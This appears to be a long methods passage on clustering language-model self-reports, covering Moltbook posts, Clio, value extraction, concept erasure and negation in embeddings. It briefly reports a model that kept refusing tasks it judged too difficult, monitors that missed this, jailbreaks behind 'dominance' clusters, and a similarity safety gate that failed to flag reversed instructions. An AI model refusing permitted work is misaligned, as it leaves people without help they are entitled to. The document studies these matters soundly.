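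They report that 62.3% of comments have little substance, adding 408,466 comments without a topic to the 47.9% that are formulaic. But 408,466 is exactly the number of comments that the language filter classed as not English, and these were never run through the topic model. Among English comments, the formulaic share is 56.0%. If the researchers had treated posts in the same way, the figure for posts would have been 24.6% instead of 4.7%. Under their method for comments, a Chinese or Spanish comment about an agent's own existence would count as having little substance.

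A template can also produce a misleading label. Wieczorek interprets one of his small topics as "AI evolution", but its keywords are "engaging", "thoughtful", "adds depth" and "thank", which look like they come from polite replies that could fit any post.

Copying between agents is harder to detect than templates. Before an agent writes, it usually reads popular posts, so one successful post about waking without memories could lead to hundreds of others. Dube and colleagues argue that agents write alike because they read the same posts, not because they learn from one another. OpenClaw does not automatically save what an agent reads on Moltbook, so the influence of a post normally ends with the session. Dube and colleagues also found an average cosine similarity of 0.23 between posts and their direct replies, which suggests that most comments do not repeat the post.

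None of the teams measured copying from one post to another. A study could do so by comparing each post with the popular posts visible just before it appeared, and then with equally popular posts from a few days later, which its author cannot have read. If posts were clearly more similar to the earlier ones, copying would partly explain the size of the categories.

### Personas

The most direct influence on self-descriptions is probably a set of files that OpenClaw places near the start of the model's input. One of them, SOUL.md, contains principles for the agent's behaviour, and another, IDENTITY.md, gives it a name and a character. Dube and colleagues found that the input of one typical agent, Corvus, contained about 25,300 tokens of fixed material before any Moltbook post, about 710 of them from the two identity files. A 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total.

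SOUL.md includes the sentence "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." Li and colleagues quote a post that begins "Every morning I wake up with no memories" and then describes checking a diary. They present it as an example of existential anxiety, but it is close to a paraphrase of the file. They also quote an agent that claims to have chosen its own name and who it would become, and interpret this as a declaration of independence. Every agent reads the line "You're becoming someone" in the same file.

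The posts can be true despite these matches, because an agent on OpenClaw starts each session with no memory of the last one beyond what the files contain. But the posts are prompted, since the file works as an elicitation prompt that readers of the site don't see. The topic models cannot show whether the same language models would write about memory and waking up without the file.

Dube and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that an agent's input largely determines what it writes, but this has weaker support. They did not test the effect of changing any file, and they inspected the files of only one agent. They point out that 24.7% of science and technology posts are about the agents themselves, compared with 5.2% of economy and finance posts, and they argue that identity files are more relevant to the first subject. But the software grouped posts by subject, so a group about token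 prices would include few self-descriptions whatever the files contained. The researchers suggest a better test, shortening SOUL.md or changing its content between sessions to see whether agents write less about themselves.

Users also write their own characters for their agents. Among the agents that received the most responses, Li and colleagues list one whose profile describes a chubby red fish living on a small computer in New Jersey, and another whose profile mentions an interest in consciousness research. When the second agent writes about consciousness, it may be following its profile. An analyst cannot read the private files, but Dube and colleagues' public dataset includes profile descriptions for some agents. Comparing posts by agents whose profiles mention consciousness with posts by agents whose profiles don't would give a rough estimate of how much of the category comes from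 characters that users wrote.

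## Summarising first and clustering afterwards

Bricknell and Wieczorek both embedded whole texts, so the software grouped them partly by language and tone. This produced Bricknell's "non-english" cluster and the group of polite replies that Wieczorek labelled "AI evolution". Researchers can avoid much of this by having a language model write down one aspect of each text, such as a theme, a value or an expressed feeling, and then clustering only these short extracts. Balani and Panda used such an extraction step when they reduced Gemini's answers to core claims, but they measured the similarity of the claims instead of clustering them.

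### What the extra step removes and adds

Reducing each answer to a short extract removes differences in length, format and phrasing before the software compares the answers. For example, a five-paragraph answer with headings and a one-line answer can both become "claims to be curious". Differences in language also disappear if the model writes every extract in English. Researchers can also subtract such differences from the embeddings mathematically, as Ko and Geiping did with debate topics, but this requires knowing beforehand which differences to subtract, while extraction only requires knowing what to keep.

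The drawback is that the summaries depend on how the extracting model interprets each text, and they cover only the question in its prompt. The table shows answers that a model might plausibly give about the six invented reports from the first section.

| | Self-report | Which feeling does the writer express? | What does the writer claim about having feelings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new question makes me curious. | curiosity | claims curiosity |
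| B | I feel curious about new ideas. | curiosity | claims curiosity |
| C | I have no feelings, I process text. | none | denies having feelings |
| D | I process text and feel nothing. | none | denies having feelings |
| E | I feel curious, but perhaps I only process text. | curiosity | claims curiosity but doubts it |
| F | Please paste the file again. | none | makes no claim |

With the first question, the request to paste a file is grouped with the two denials because all three extracts are "none", and the doubt in E is lost. No clustering method can correct this, because the original texts are not part of its input. The second question solves both problems, but a researcher who thinks of asking it already expects denials and doubts, so writing it takes some of the planning that bottom-up discovery is meant to avoid.

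The extracts are also in the extracting model's vocabulary. If it writes "contentment" for satisfaction, relief and quiet pleasure, three kinds of report are merged into one. Uniform wording also makes clusters look tight, so the silhouette score can rise even when the original answers varied widely. A researcher can check for this by extracting twice, with different models or differently worded questions, and comparing the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index.

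### Clio, step by step

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published its design and prompts in *Clio*. The system is usually used to study what users want from Claude, but the same steps would work on self-reports.

The analyst starts with a sample of conversations and a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answers the question for each conversation in at most two sentences, in English and without proper nouns. Clio supplies the opening words of the answer ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), so all the summaries have nearly the same form. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the choice of question influences which conversations are close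 together. If the analyst asked about the user's prompting style instead, the same conversations would form different clusters.

Clio then embeds each summary with all-mpnet-base-v2 and runs k-means directly on the embeddings, using UMAP only to draw a map for browsing. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well on what they describe as a continuous range of conversation types without clear separations. If so, the borders between clusters are drawn for convenience, and choosing a different number of clusters would move them. The team does not disclose how many clusters it uses, because people who abuse Claude could use the numbers to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the clusters.

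Next, the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, and is told to describe what sets the cluster apart. This improves on a list of keywords, which provides nothing to compare the cluster with.

To build a hierarchy, Clio embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category and renames the categories to match their contents. The process repeats until the top level is small enough to read. The prompts for this stage include a slight preference for names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That suits a tool for finding misuse, but it could distort a study of self-reports.

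The summaries show the same bias. Reviewers compared 200 of them with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. With self-reports, the equivalent mistake would be to keep one sentence about dread and drop the disclaimers that make up the rest of the answer.

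For privacy, Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Clio unsuitable for finding rare behaviour. But a minimum number of accounts would be useful on a site like Moltbook, which has very prolific authors.

### The test with known topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects within each, write user requests about them and continue the conversations. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the categories, and Claude then assigned each cluster to whichever of the 20 fitted best. This placed 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful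 subjects, with 18 categories, 84% were placed correctly.

Clio only had to sort its clusters into categories that people had already written, so this did not test whether it could find categories itself. Tamkin and colleagues also let Clio build its own top-level categories from the same data, but they judged the result by eye. Most of it looked sensible, but Clio split most of the conversations about books between a category on literature and one on global politics, culture and society. It also put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics into a category that included troubleshooting technology.

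The 94% figure also depends on the number of clusters, which is undisclosed. If the clusters are very small, nearly all of them contain a single topic, and the test mostly measures how well Claude matches cluster names to category names. The data were probably easier than real conversations, because Claude wrote each test conversation about a single subject. The set therefore lacks the long, mixed conversations that caused most of the errors in the review of real summaries. Because Claude models both wrote and summarised the conversations, the test can't measure how Clio handles text from other models.

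Accuracy was similar across the 15 languages, from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English, which is good evidence that the summaries work in all of them. It is weaker evidence that language has no effect on the clusters, because a cluster containing only Spanish questions about pensions would still count as correct if it were placed under financial planning.

More importantly for self-reports, the test was about topics, and telling finance from fitness is much easier than telling a claim of curiosity from a doubt about it or a mere mention of it. A researcher could build a similar test for self-reports by having several models write answers with a known feeling and stance, then counting how many extracts preserve both.

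### Situations that bring out affect

Anthropic later used Clio on a question closer to self-reports. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model), Anthropic examined "apparent affect", meaning behaviour and expressions that people would associate with emotion in a human. The term covers enthusiastic replies and self-criticism as well as statements in which a model describes its own state.

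The researchers ran Clio on Claude.ai conversations with existing models to find situations that bring out affect. They wanted to recreate these situations and see how the new model responded.

| Model's apparent affect | Share of conversations | Main situations, as a share of that row |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.7% | failed task plus criticism from the user (97%); strongly abusive language (8.6%, overlapping with the first); attempts to bypass the model's safeguards (1.5%); distressed users who reject help (1.5%) |
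| Neutral | 52.4% | very varied |
| Positive | 40.6% | successful help with a task (92.8%); good news from the user (4.2%) |

The categories in the last column describe what happened in the conversation, not what the model said it felt, so they help show where self-reports come from. Starting from affect also made very small groups visible. Attempts to bypass safeguards account for 1.5% of the 1.7% of conversations selected for affect, or about one conversation in 3,900, and clustering all conversations by subject would probably have scattered them.

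Anthropic describes these situations as the causes of the affect, but the figures only show what the negative conversations had in common. They don't include how often a failed task and an annoyed user produced no negative affect, so the strength of the trigger is unknown.

The simulations only partly address this question. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in 30 conversations per cluster, with a persona and a situation based on the clusters. Claude Mythos Preview generally showed no strong negative affect. The older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had become more and more distressed when a user kept criticising them, and had sometimes taken on the mood of a distressed user. The contrast is believable, but a reaction that occurs in 1% of conversations has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a set of 30.

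The simulated situations were also ones that had upset earlier models, so they could miss whatever is specific to the new one. Several people who used Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it gave up on a task as too difficult, said it did not wish to continue and kept refusing. The language models Anthropic uses to monitor affect did not catch these cases. Saying that one doesn't want to continue is a self-report of a preference, but it can be said calmly, and a monitor that looks for emotion will then miss it.

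Another test in the card shows how an extractor that looks for expressed emotion can miss a description of an emotion. Asked about its uncertain nature, Claude Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance. Not distress exactly". A language model rated the emotion expressed in this answer at 1.2 out of 10, but probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, found signs of depression-related concepts two standard deviations above their average. Across 450 such questions, the ratings and the probes agreed only loosely, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.46.

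The wording of that answer is typical. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that assessed the model for the card, found that the model usually hedged its talk of experience with the phrase "something that functions like". An extractor that reduces such an answer to "resistance" or "curiosity" drops the hedge, and the resulting clusters will make the model seem more certain of its feelings than its full answers did.

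### Values that no checklist would have included

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the values that Claude expresses in conversations with people. The researchers took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for interpretation as well as facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each of Claude's responses as short labels, such as "intellectual curiosity", which produced 3,307 different labels. The researchers grouped these into 266 clusters with k-means, then combined the clusters into 26 and finally into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

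"Values in the Wild" clustered the labels instead of the conversations, which had two advantages. A conversation could contribute to several clusters, which was useful because conversations had four values on average. Each label also apparently counted once in the clustering, however often it occurred, since there are only about 12 labels per cluster. This kept common labels like "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, from crowding out rare ones.

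This probably contributed to the study's most unexpected finding. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, reports a few rare clusters that ran against Claude's training, including "dominance" and "amorality". A checklist based on Anthropic's stated aims for Claude (helpful, honest and harmless) would not have included either. Anthropic thinks the most likely explanation is jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks can concern any subject, so value labels bring together conversations that clustering by topic would spread out.

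The explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the labels. Fiction is another possible source, because Claude can write a tyrant's speech that gets labelled "dominance" without the user having jailbroken it. Anthropic could compare how often its safety classifiers flagged conversations in these clusters and in the rest of the sample. If jailbreaks are the cause, the clusters mainly reflect what some users did to Claude, much as Bricknell's sensual cluster reflected the conversations he fed to DeepSeek V3.

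These values are not reports of inner states. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, and they judge this from the response alone. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the extractor may record "personal agency", even though Claude said nothing about itself. A self-report would be a statement such as "I value personal agency", which could also be false.

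According to Huang and colleagues, Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request was likely to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic suggests that this resistance might reveal Claude's "deepest, most immovable values", but the method doesn't support going that far. The resistance may show little more than that Claude had learned to refuse such requests.

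The extractor's instructions also affected the results. The extractor could infer Claude's values from the advice Claude gave, but to protect users' privacy it could record only the values they stated outright. It found at least one value from Claude in 98.6% of conversations and at least one from the user in 45.1%, a gap that Huang and colleagues attribute to the different rules. Someone who saw only the extracts might conclude that Claude brings up values far more than users do.

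Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time. That is reassuring about errors, but a label such as "helpfulness" fits almost any conversation with an assistant, and reviewers checking a finished list may not notice missing values. Having people list the values before they see Claude's list would be more informative. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude, as the extractor, may have been biased towards finding behaviour close to its own principles.

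### Counting keywords

A small study can use extraction without any clustering software. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether models act on the preferences they state, so they first had to find out which subjects each model favoured. They gave three Claude models three prompts. One invited the model to talk about anything it liked. The other two asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, either if it could choose anything or if it had complete freedom.

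Tagliabue and Dung sent each prompt to each model 100 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku then picked five keywords from every answer, giving 500 keywords for each combination of model and prompt. They ranked the keywords by frequency, listed the ten most frequent and used the top two from each prompt in their next experiment. The table shows those top two and how often each occurred.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
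|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about anything | liminal (31), spaces (29) | communication (53), AI (29) | evolution (55), communication (44) |
| Most like, if it could select anything | consciousness (74), understanding (66) | consciousness (80), experience (55) | AI (78), creativity (49) |
| Most like, with complete freedom | understanding (84), consciousness (49) | consciousness (79), understanding (63) | creativity (44), language (40) |

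Tagliabue and Dung report that the keyword lists overlapped, which reduced six keywords per model to four topics. The published counts contain four different words for Opus 4 but five for each of the two Sonnet models. The researchers presumably merged or dropped one word for each Sonnet model, but the paper gives no rule for this.

Counting words treats related words as unrelated, a weakness that clustering embeddings would reduce. Opus 4 often wrote about "liminal spaces", and this one phrase took the top two places for the first prompt. For the third prompt, "metaphors" (18) and "metaphor" (17) came ninth and tenth as separate entries, but together they could have come fifth. Tagliabue and Dung noticed that Opus 4 frequently hinted at consciousness without using the word, and concluded that this favours a classifier based on meaning over one based on keywords.

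The wording of the prompt also affected the keywords. "Consciousness" came up 74 times when Opus 4 could select anything, but it was not among the ten most frequent keywords after the first prompt. This may be partly because the first prompt invites a model to start talking, and Opus 4 often did, for example about tidal pools and sea life. The other two prompts ask for a preference, so only the answers to those are clearly self-reports.

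For the next experiment, Tagliabue and Dung built a virtual space with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Over ten sessions of free exploration, the favourite topics made up 42% of the letters that Opus 4 read and 55% of those that Sonnet 4 read. For Sonnet 3.7 the share was 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Opus 4 still read these letters most often when their room cost ten times as much to enter as the criticism room. When the criticism room offered the highest reward, both Sonnet models moved there.

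Few studies of self-reports check them against behaviour in this way, and for two of the three models the keywords predicted what the model would read. But the alternatives were coding, drudgery and insults, so a model that prefers any philosophical conversation to those would have chosen the favourite room whichever philosophical keywords the count had produced. A fifth room, with letters on another model's favourite topics, would have tested whether the keywords captured preferences particular to each model.

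## When clusters follow style, source or model instead of content

Bricknell, the Dreamachine team and the Moltbook researchers had no correct grouping to compare their clusters with, so they could not measure how much of the clustering came from what the texts claim. With court summaries and policy documents, researchers can check whether clusters follow topic or source, because people have already sorted many of those texts by topic and the records name the source of each one.

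In such an experiment the source is a confounder, a property that shapes the clusters but is not what the researcher wants to study. For self-reports, the likely confounders are the model that wrote the answer, the language, the prompt that elicited it, and the style (length, format, vocabulary and tone).

### Texts with known topics

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who embeds senators' tweets together with summaries of bills and runs k-means. Some clusters consist mostly of tweets and others mostly of bills, even when both kinds of text discuss immigration. This happens partly because developers often train embedding models on batches of texts from a single source. The models are rarely trained to compare a tweet with a bill, so the two kinds of text can end up in different regions of the embedding space.

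The team measured the effect in two main ways, both before and after removing the source or the language from the embeddings. First, they ran k-means with 21 clusters on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that human coders had sorted into 21 topics, such as education. They compared the clusters with the coders' topics using the adjusted Rand index (0 for a chance match, 1 for a perfect one). Second, they took documents that describe the same event, such as summaries of one Swiss court decision in German and French, and counted how often a summary's nearest neighbour was its counterpart in the other language.

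| Embedding model | Bills and newspapers, match with topics | Orders and newspapers, match with topics | German and French, counterpart is nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.148 → 0.268 | 0.123 → 0.228 | 0.8% → 3.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.162 → 0.282 | 0.151 → 0.217 | 2.1% → 5.0% |
| GIST-small | 0.171 → 0.328 | 0.200 → 0.283 | 1.1% → 7.5% |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.122 → 0.250 | 0.127 → 0.161 | 59.6% → 76.7% |
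| Multilingual E5-small | 0.085 → 0.207 | 0.099 → 0.101 | 5.1% → 56.3% |
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.066 → 0.170 | 0.082 → 0.103 | 30.0% → 85.2% |

Removing the source improved the clusters for all ten embedding models tested, and often nearly doubled their match with the human topics. But even 0.328 is far from a perfect match of 1, so most of the disagreement between k-means and the human coders has some other cause.

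The last column shows the largest gains, but they depend on how well a model represents both languages. Multilingual E5-small evidently placed German and French versions of the same case in comparable positions, but a large overall shift between the languages hid this. With the shift removed, it found the counterpart eleven times as often. Removing the shift helped the first two models in the table little, because they learned mainly from English text and represent German and French legal prose badly. They are also the models that Dube and colleagues used on Moltbook posts and that Anthropic used in Clio. Clio avoids the problem by summarising in English before it embeds anything, and Dube and colleagues avoided it by dropping posts in other languages.

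### How linear concept erasure works

Fan and colleagues removed the source with linear concept erasure. The aim is to change the embeddings as little as possible while making the source useless to any linear classifier, so that the best such classifier can do no better than always guessing the commonest source. They used an algorithm called LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. For two sources it comes down to

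x′ = x − s(x) × d

Here x is a text's embedding and d is the difference between the average embeddings of the two sources. The score s(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus a constant. LEACE chooses the weights so that the score predicts the source as well as a linear formula can, and scales them so that the average score is 1 higher in one source than in the other. Subtracting s(x) × d therefore makes the two average embeddings equal. A text moves further the more typical it looks of its source, and hardly moves if it could have come from either. With three sources, LEACE removes two directions instead of one.

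The calculation needs a label for every text used to fit it, but the fitted formula works on new texts without labels. It takes little computing time, and the researcher can run any clustering method on the result.

To check whether the formula damaged the embeddings, the team also fitted it on one collection and applied it to unrelated benchmarks of legal search, news search and sentence similarity. The scores hardly changed. A cruder alternative is to delete the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This sometimes worked as well as LEACE on the court summaries, but it sharply lowered the benchmark scores.

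Erasing a confounder helps most when it dominates the embeddings. Across the datasets with paired documents, the share of variation along the first principal component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement from erasure. For the German and French summaries, that component separated the two languages almost perfectly.

Removing the source fails when there are many small sources. One set of English news articles came from dozens of outlets, some with only a handful of articles, and removing the outlet did not make counterparts easier to find. A study of self-reports with five answers from each of forty models would probably have the same problem, and grouping the models by developer might be the only way to get enough texts per label.

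### Erasure without labels

Researchers who collect self-reports through an API know which model wrote each answer, but on Moltbook they often don't, because the user chooses the model and may change it. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested whether the confounding signal to remove can be identified from the embeddings alone.

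The simplest of their successful methods runs k-means on the embeddings, chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, and uses LEACE to erase the cluster labels as if they were source labels. Another method deletes the first principal component. A third trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and erases 32 of its directions. The researchers used the true labels only to measure the results. In the table, "traceable" is the AUC of a linear classifier trained to recover the source or language after erasure (0.5 is chance). "Useful" is the share of documents whose counterpart is among their ten nearest neighbors, except in the last row, where it is the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster.

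| Texts, confounder, embedding model | No erasure: traceable / useful | k-means labels: traceable / useful | True labels: traceable / useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, 3 languages, E5-small | 0.999 / 0.492 | 0.577 / 0.969 | 0.577 / 0.969 |
| News articles, 4 languages, E5-small | 1.000 / 0.597 | 0.797 / 0.814 | 0.649 / 0.877 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, 3 sources, E5-small | 0.999 / 0.626 | 0.699 / 0.787 | 0.615 / 0.800 |
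| The same, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.986 / 0.697 | 0.950 / 0.715 | 0.611 / 0.749 |
| Policy texts, 3 sources, E5-small | 1.000 / 0.242 | 0.879 / 0.320 | 0.658 / 0.352 |

On the Swiss summaries, the method without labels did exactly as well as the method with them, because k-means had found the three languages. On the Supreme Court summaries with MiniLM, it had almost no effect. Kiepura and colleagues traced the difference to how well the clusters matched the sources. Finding the right number of clusters did not guarantee a match. In a version with two sources, both embedding models led to two clusters. With E5-small the clusters agreed with the sources (an adjusted Rand index of 0.85), but with MiniLM the agreement was close to zero.

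The other cause of failure is removing too little. Three languages differ along two directions, so deleting only the first principal component from the Swiss embeddings left the language easy to recover (0.906). Deleting two lowered this to 0.634 and raised the share of counterparts found from 0.897 to 0.968. But the broad interventions, which deleted many directions, reduced search quality on texts from other fields.

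Kiepura and colleagues also found that after linear erasure with the true labels, a small neural network could still recover the language of the Swiss summaries with an AUC of 0.923. In pipelines like BERTopic, UMAP connects each text to its nearest neighbours, and the remaining differences could cause it to separate the sources again. Both teams tested clustering only with k-means, so nobody has shown that the gains survive UMAP and HDBSCAN.

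The method without labels has a more basic weakness for self-reports, because it treats the largest division in the data as a nuisance. If a few models were asked whether they have feelings, the largest division may be between those that claim feelings and those that deny them. In the six invented reports from the first section, k-means with two clusters separates the curious answers from the denials. Erasing that division would give the two groups the same average embedding and so delete the finding. Erasure without labels is therefore reasonable only after someone has read a sample from each cluster and decided that the difference between them is of no interest.

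### A sentence and its denial

Erasure removes differences that embeddings exaggerate, but embeddings also understate the difference between a claim and its denial. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people rate as nearly equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". For eight of nine embedding models, the headline was closer to its negation than to this paraphrase. With gte-base-en-v1.5, the similarities were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. For the ninth model, multilingual E5, both were 0.95.

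Cao repeated the comparison on a public collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using a tool that adds or deletes "not" to make the negated versions. The similarity between a sentence and its negation was between 0.6 and 1 for every model. The paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases on average when the two sentences were rated nearly equivalent, but only about half the time when they were rated roughly equivalent.

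The task in SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark, is to pick the paraphrase from three sentences that all mix negations with antonyms, so counting shared words doesn't help. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

| Embedding model | Simple test: paraphrase closer than negation | Harder test | Harder test after re-weighting (200 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.5% | 32.1% | 45.2% |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 79.3% | 48.0% | 65.7% |
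| e5-base-v2 | 72.6% | 54.6% | 71.3% |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 83.6% | 66.5% | 80.6% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 76.4% | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | not tested | 81.8% | 87.4% |

The last column shows Cao's proposed fix, which leaves the embedding model alone and changes the weight of each number in its output. For each position k in the embedding, Cao calculates how much that position adds to the similarity of paraphrases and subtracts how much it adds to the similarity of negations. The average over the training examples, v(k), is high for positions that help to tell the two apart. The weight is then

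w(k) = exp(a × v(k)) / Σ exp(a × v(j))

with the sum running over all positions j, and a is a setting that controls how strongly the weights differ. Two hundred examples were enough for most of the gain. On the simple test, where the training data were also simple negations, the improvement was smaller, 4.7 percentage points on average for the eight newer models. The price was about one point of correlation with the human similarity ratings (86.6 to 85.7). Cao recommends the weighted version only for tasks in which negation matters and the ordinary version for finding topics. Anyone clustering self-reports wants both at once.

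*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a more laborious method, retraining the embedding model on triples of sentences written by a language model. The triples cover hedging as well as negation, which makes the method attractive for self-reports, where hedges like "I may feel something" are common.

Comparing a sentence's similarity to its negation with its similarity to a paraphrase is a biased test of whether embeddings capture meaning, because the negation keeps nearly every word of the original while the paraphrase replaces many. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, built a small set of sentence pairs that varies meaning and word overlap separately. When word overlap was equal, the two best of nine embedding setups ranked paraphrases above reversals in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The setup from the commercial system that Frias was auditing did no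 better than chance. So the better models do encode a reversal, but differences in wording usually affect the score more. The percentages are rough because the set has only ten pairs per combination of meaning and overlap, and one annotator.

The audited system was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning, but it caught none of the 56 such changes Frias tried. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest pain, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. The system did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In a separately written test set, faithful rewrites looked more altered than weakened ones in about seven of eight comparisons.

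For self-reports this leads to two opposite errors. "I feel curious" and "I do not feel curious" share almost all their words, so they will often land in one cluster, which the keywords will describe as curiosity. But chatbots seldom deny a feeling so briefly. They tend to write a stock paragraph about being a language model that processes text, and those paragraphs are similar enough to form their own cluster. A researcher may mistake this cluster of disclaimers for a cluster of denials. It would probably include a response that gives the disclaimer and then reports something like curiosity, and leave out one that denies curiosity in an original way.

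The invented vectors for the six reports make grouping by content look easier than it is. C and D are far from A and B both because the example gives them different numbers and because they use different words. A seventh report, "A new question does not make me curious", would probably be next to A.

### When the model and the stance go together

In a study of several language models, the strongest confounder is probably which model wrote the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five 2024 chatbots (from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. On held-out answers, the classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal is in which words each model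 tends to use.

The habits are hard to suppress. In a test with four open models, telling them to write at most 100 words in one paragraph lowered a classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and forbidding lists and bold type lowered it to 91.4%. The classifier was still more than 90% accurate after another language model rephrased or translated the answers, and it did much better than chance on summaries of them.

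These figures don't show that clusters will follow the model, because a classifier uses whatever distinguishes the chatbots, while clustering picks up whatever varies most. If the prompts range from cooking to tax law, the answers will differ far more in subject than in writing habits. But if the answers all respond to a single question about feelings, writing habits could easily be the largest difference left.

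The obvious response is to erase the identity of the model. Whether this is safe depends on whether the models also differ in stance. Suppose 100 answers come from model A, which denies having experience in 90 of them and claims it in 10, and 100 come from model B, which does the reverse. The correlation between model and stance is

(90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / (100 × 100) = 0.8

Suppose also each embedding has only two numbers. The first records stance, 1 for a denial and −1 for a claim. The second records writing style, 1 for A and −1 for B. The average embedding is (0.8, 1) for A and (−0.8, −1) for B, so d = (1.6, 2). The second number predicts the model perfectly, so the score s(x) is half of it, which makes the average scores of A and B differ by 1. Erasure then sets every style number to zero, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.8 from the stance number of A's answers and adds 0.8 to the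 stance number of B's.

| | Number of answers | Stance number before erasure | Stance number after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denies experience | 90 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A claims experience | 10 | −1 | −1.8 |
| B denies experience | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B claims experience | 90 | −1 | −0.2 |

Denials and claims were 2 apart before the erasure, but A's typical denial is now only 0.4 from B's typical claim. k-means with three clusters puts A's denials and B's claims, 180 answers in all, in one cluster. The other two clusters are the ten claims from A and the ten denials from B, which are unusual answers for the models that gave them. A researcher who read these clusters without knowing about the erasure would be puzzled.

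In this example, erasure removes 64% of the variation in the stance number, which is the square of the correlation. With 70 denials against 30, the correlation is 0.4 and erasure removes 16%, so denials and claims stay well separated. With 50 against 50, it removes nothing. If model A always denied and model B always claimed, it would remove all the variation. Real embeddings spread stance over many numbers and, as the negation tests show, record it weakly, so the loss could be harder to notice than in the example.

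The large gains from erasure were measured on balanced collections. Every Swiss court decision in the experiments exists in each language, so content and language are independent, as in the case of 50 against 50. Kiepura and colleagues also limited their policy texts to 64 per topic from each source. Fan and colleagues' mathematical argument for the method assumes that content and confounder are uncorrelated, and they warn that erasure may add a bias of its own when the two are correlated. Kiepura and colleagues say they did not study that case, writing style or authorship. So there is good evidence that erasure works for languages and document sources in balanced collections, but none that it works for the identity of a chatbot in an unbalanced collection of self-reports.

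One can fit the eraser on texts in which model and stance are independent, then apply it to all the answers. For A and B, that would mean 10 denials and 10 claims from each, and these 40 texts are too few to estimate a direction in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. A better source might be the same models' answers to questions unrelated to themselves, such as how to repair a bicycle, since these would show the models' writing habits without the stance. Sun and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that this would work. Their classifiers, trained on answers to one set of prompts, still identified the four open models with 88% to 99% accuracy on answers to other prompts. But recognising a model is easier than removing its style, so the idea needs a test.

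Researchers can also avoid the problem when they collect the answers. In Dadfar's experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt moved all three models from words of felt experience to mechanical ones, so the same model can give both kinds of report. A study that used both versions of the prompt with every model would have claims and denials from each. The prompt version would then be a confounder too, but the researcher would control it.

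### Checks to run on any clustering of self-reports

Before naming clusters, researchers should make a table of clusters against models, prompts and answer length, which takes a few minutes. Adjusted mutual information, which Kong and colleagues used to compare clusters with conversations, summarizes such a table in one number. If a cluster contains mostly long answers, the researcher can cut every answer to its first 100 words and cluster again.

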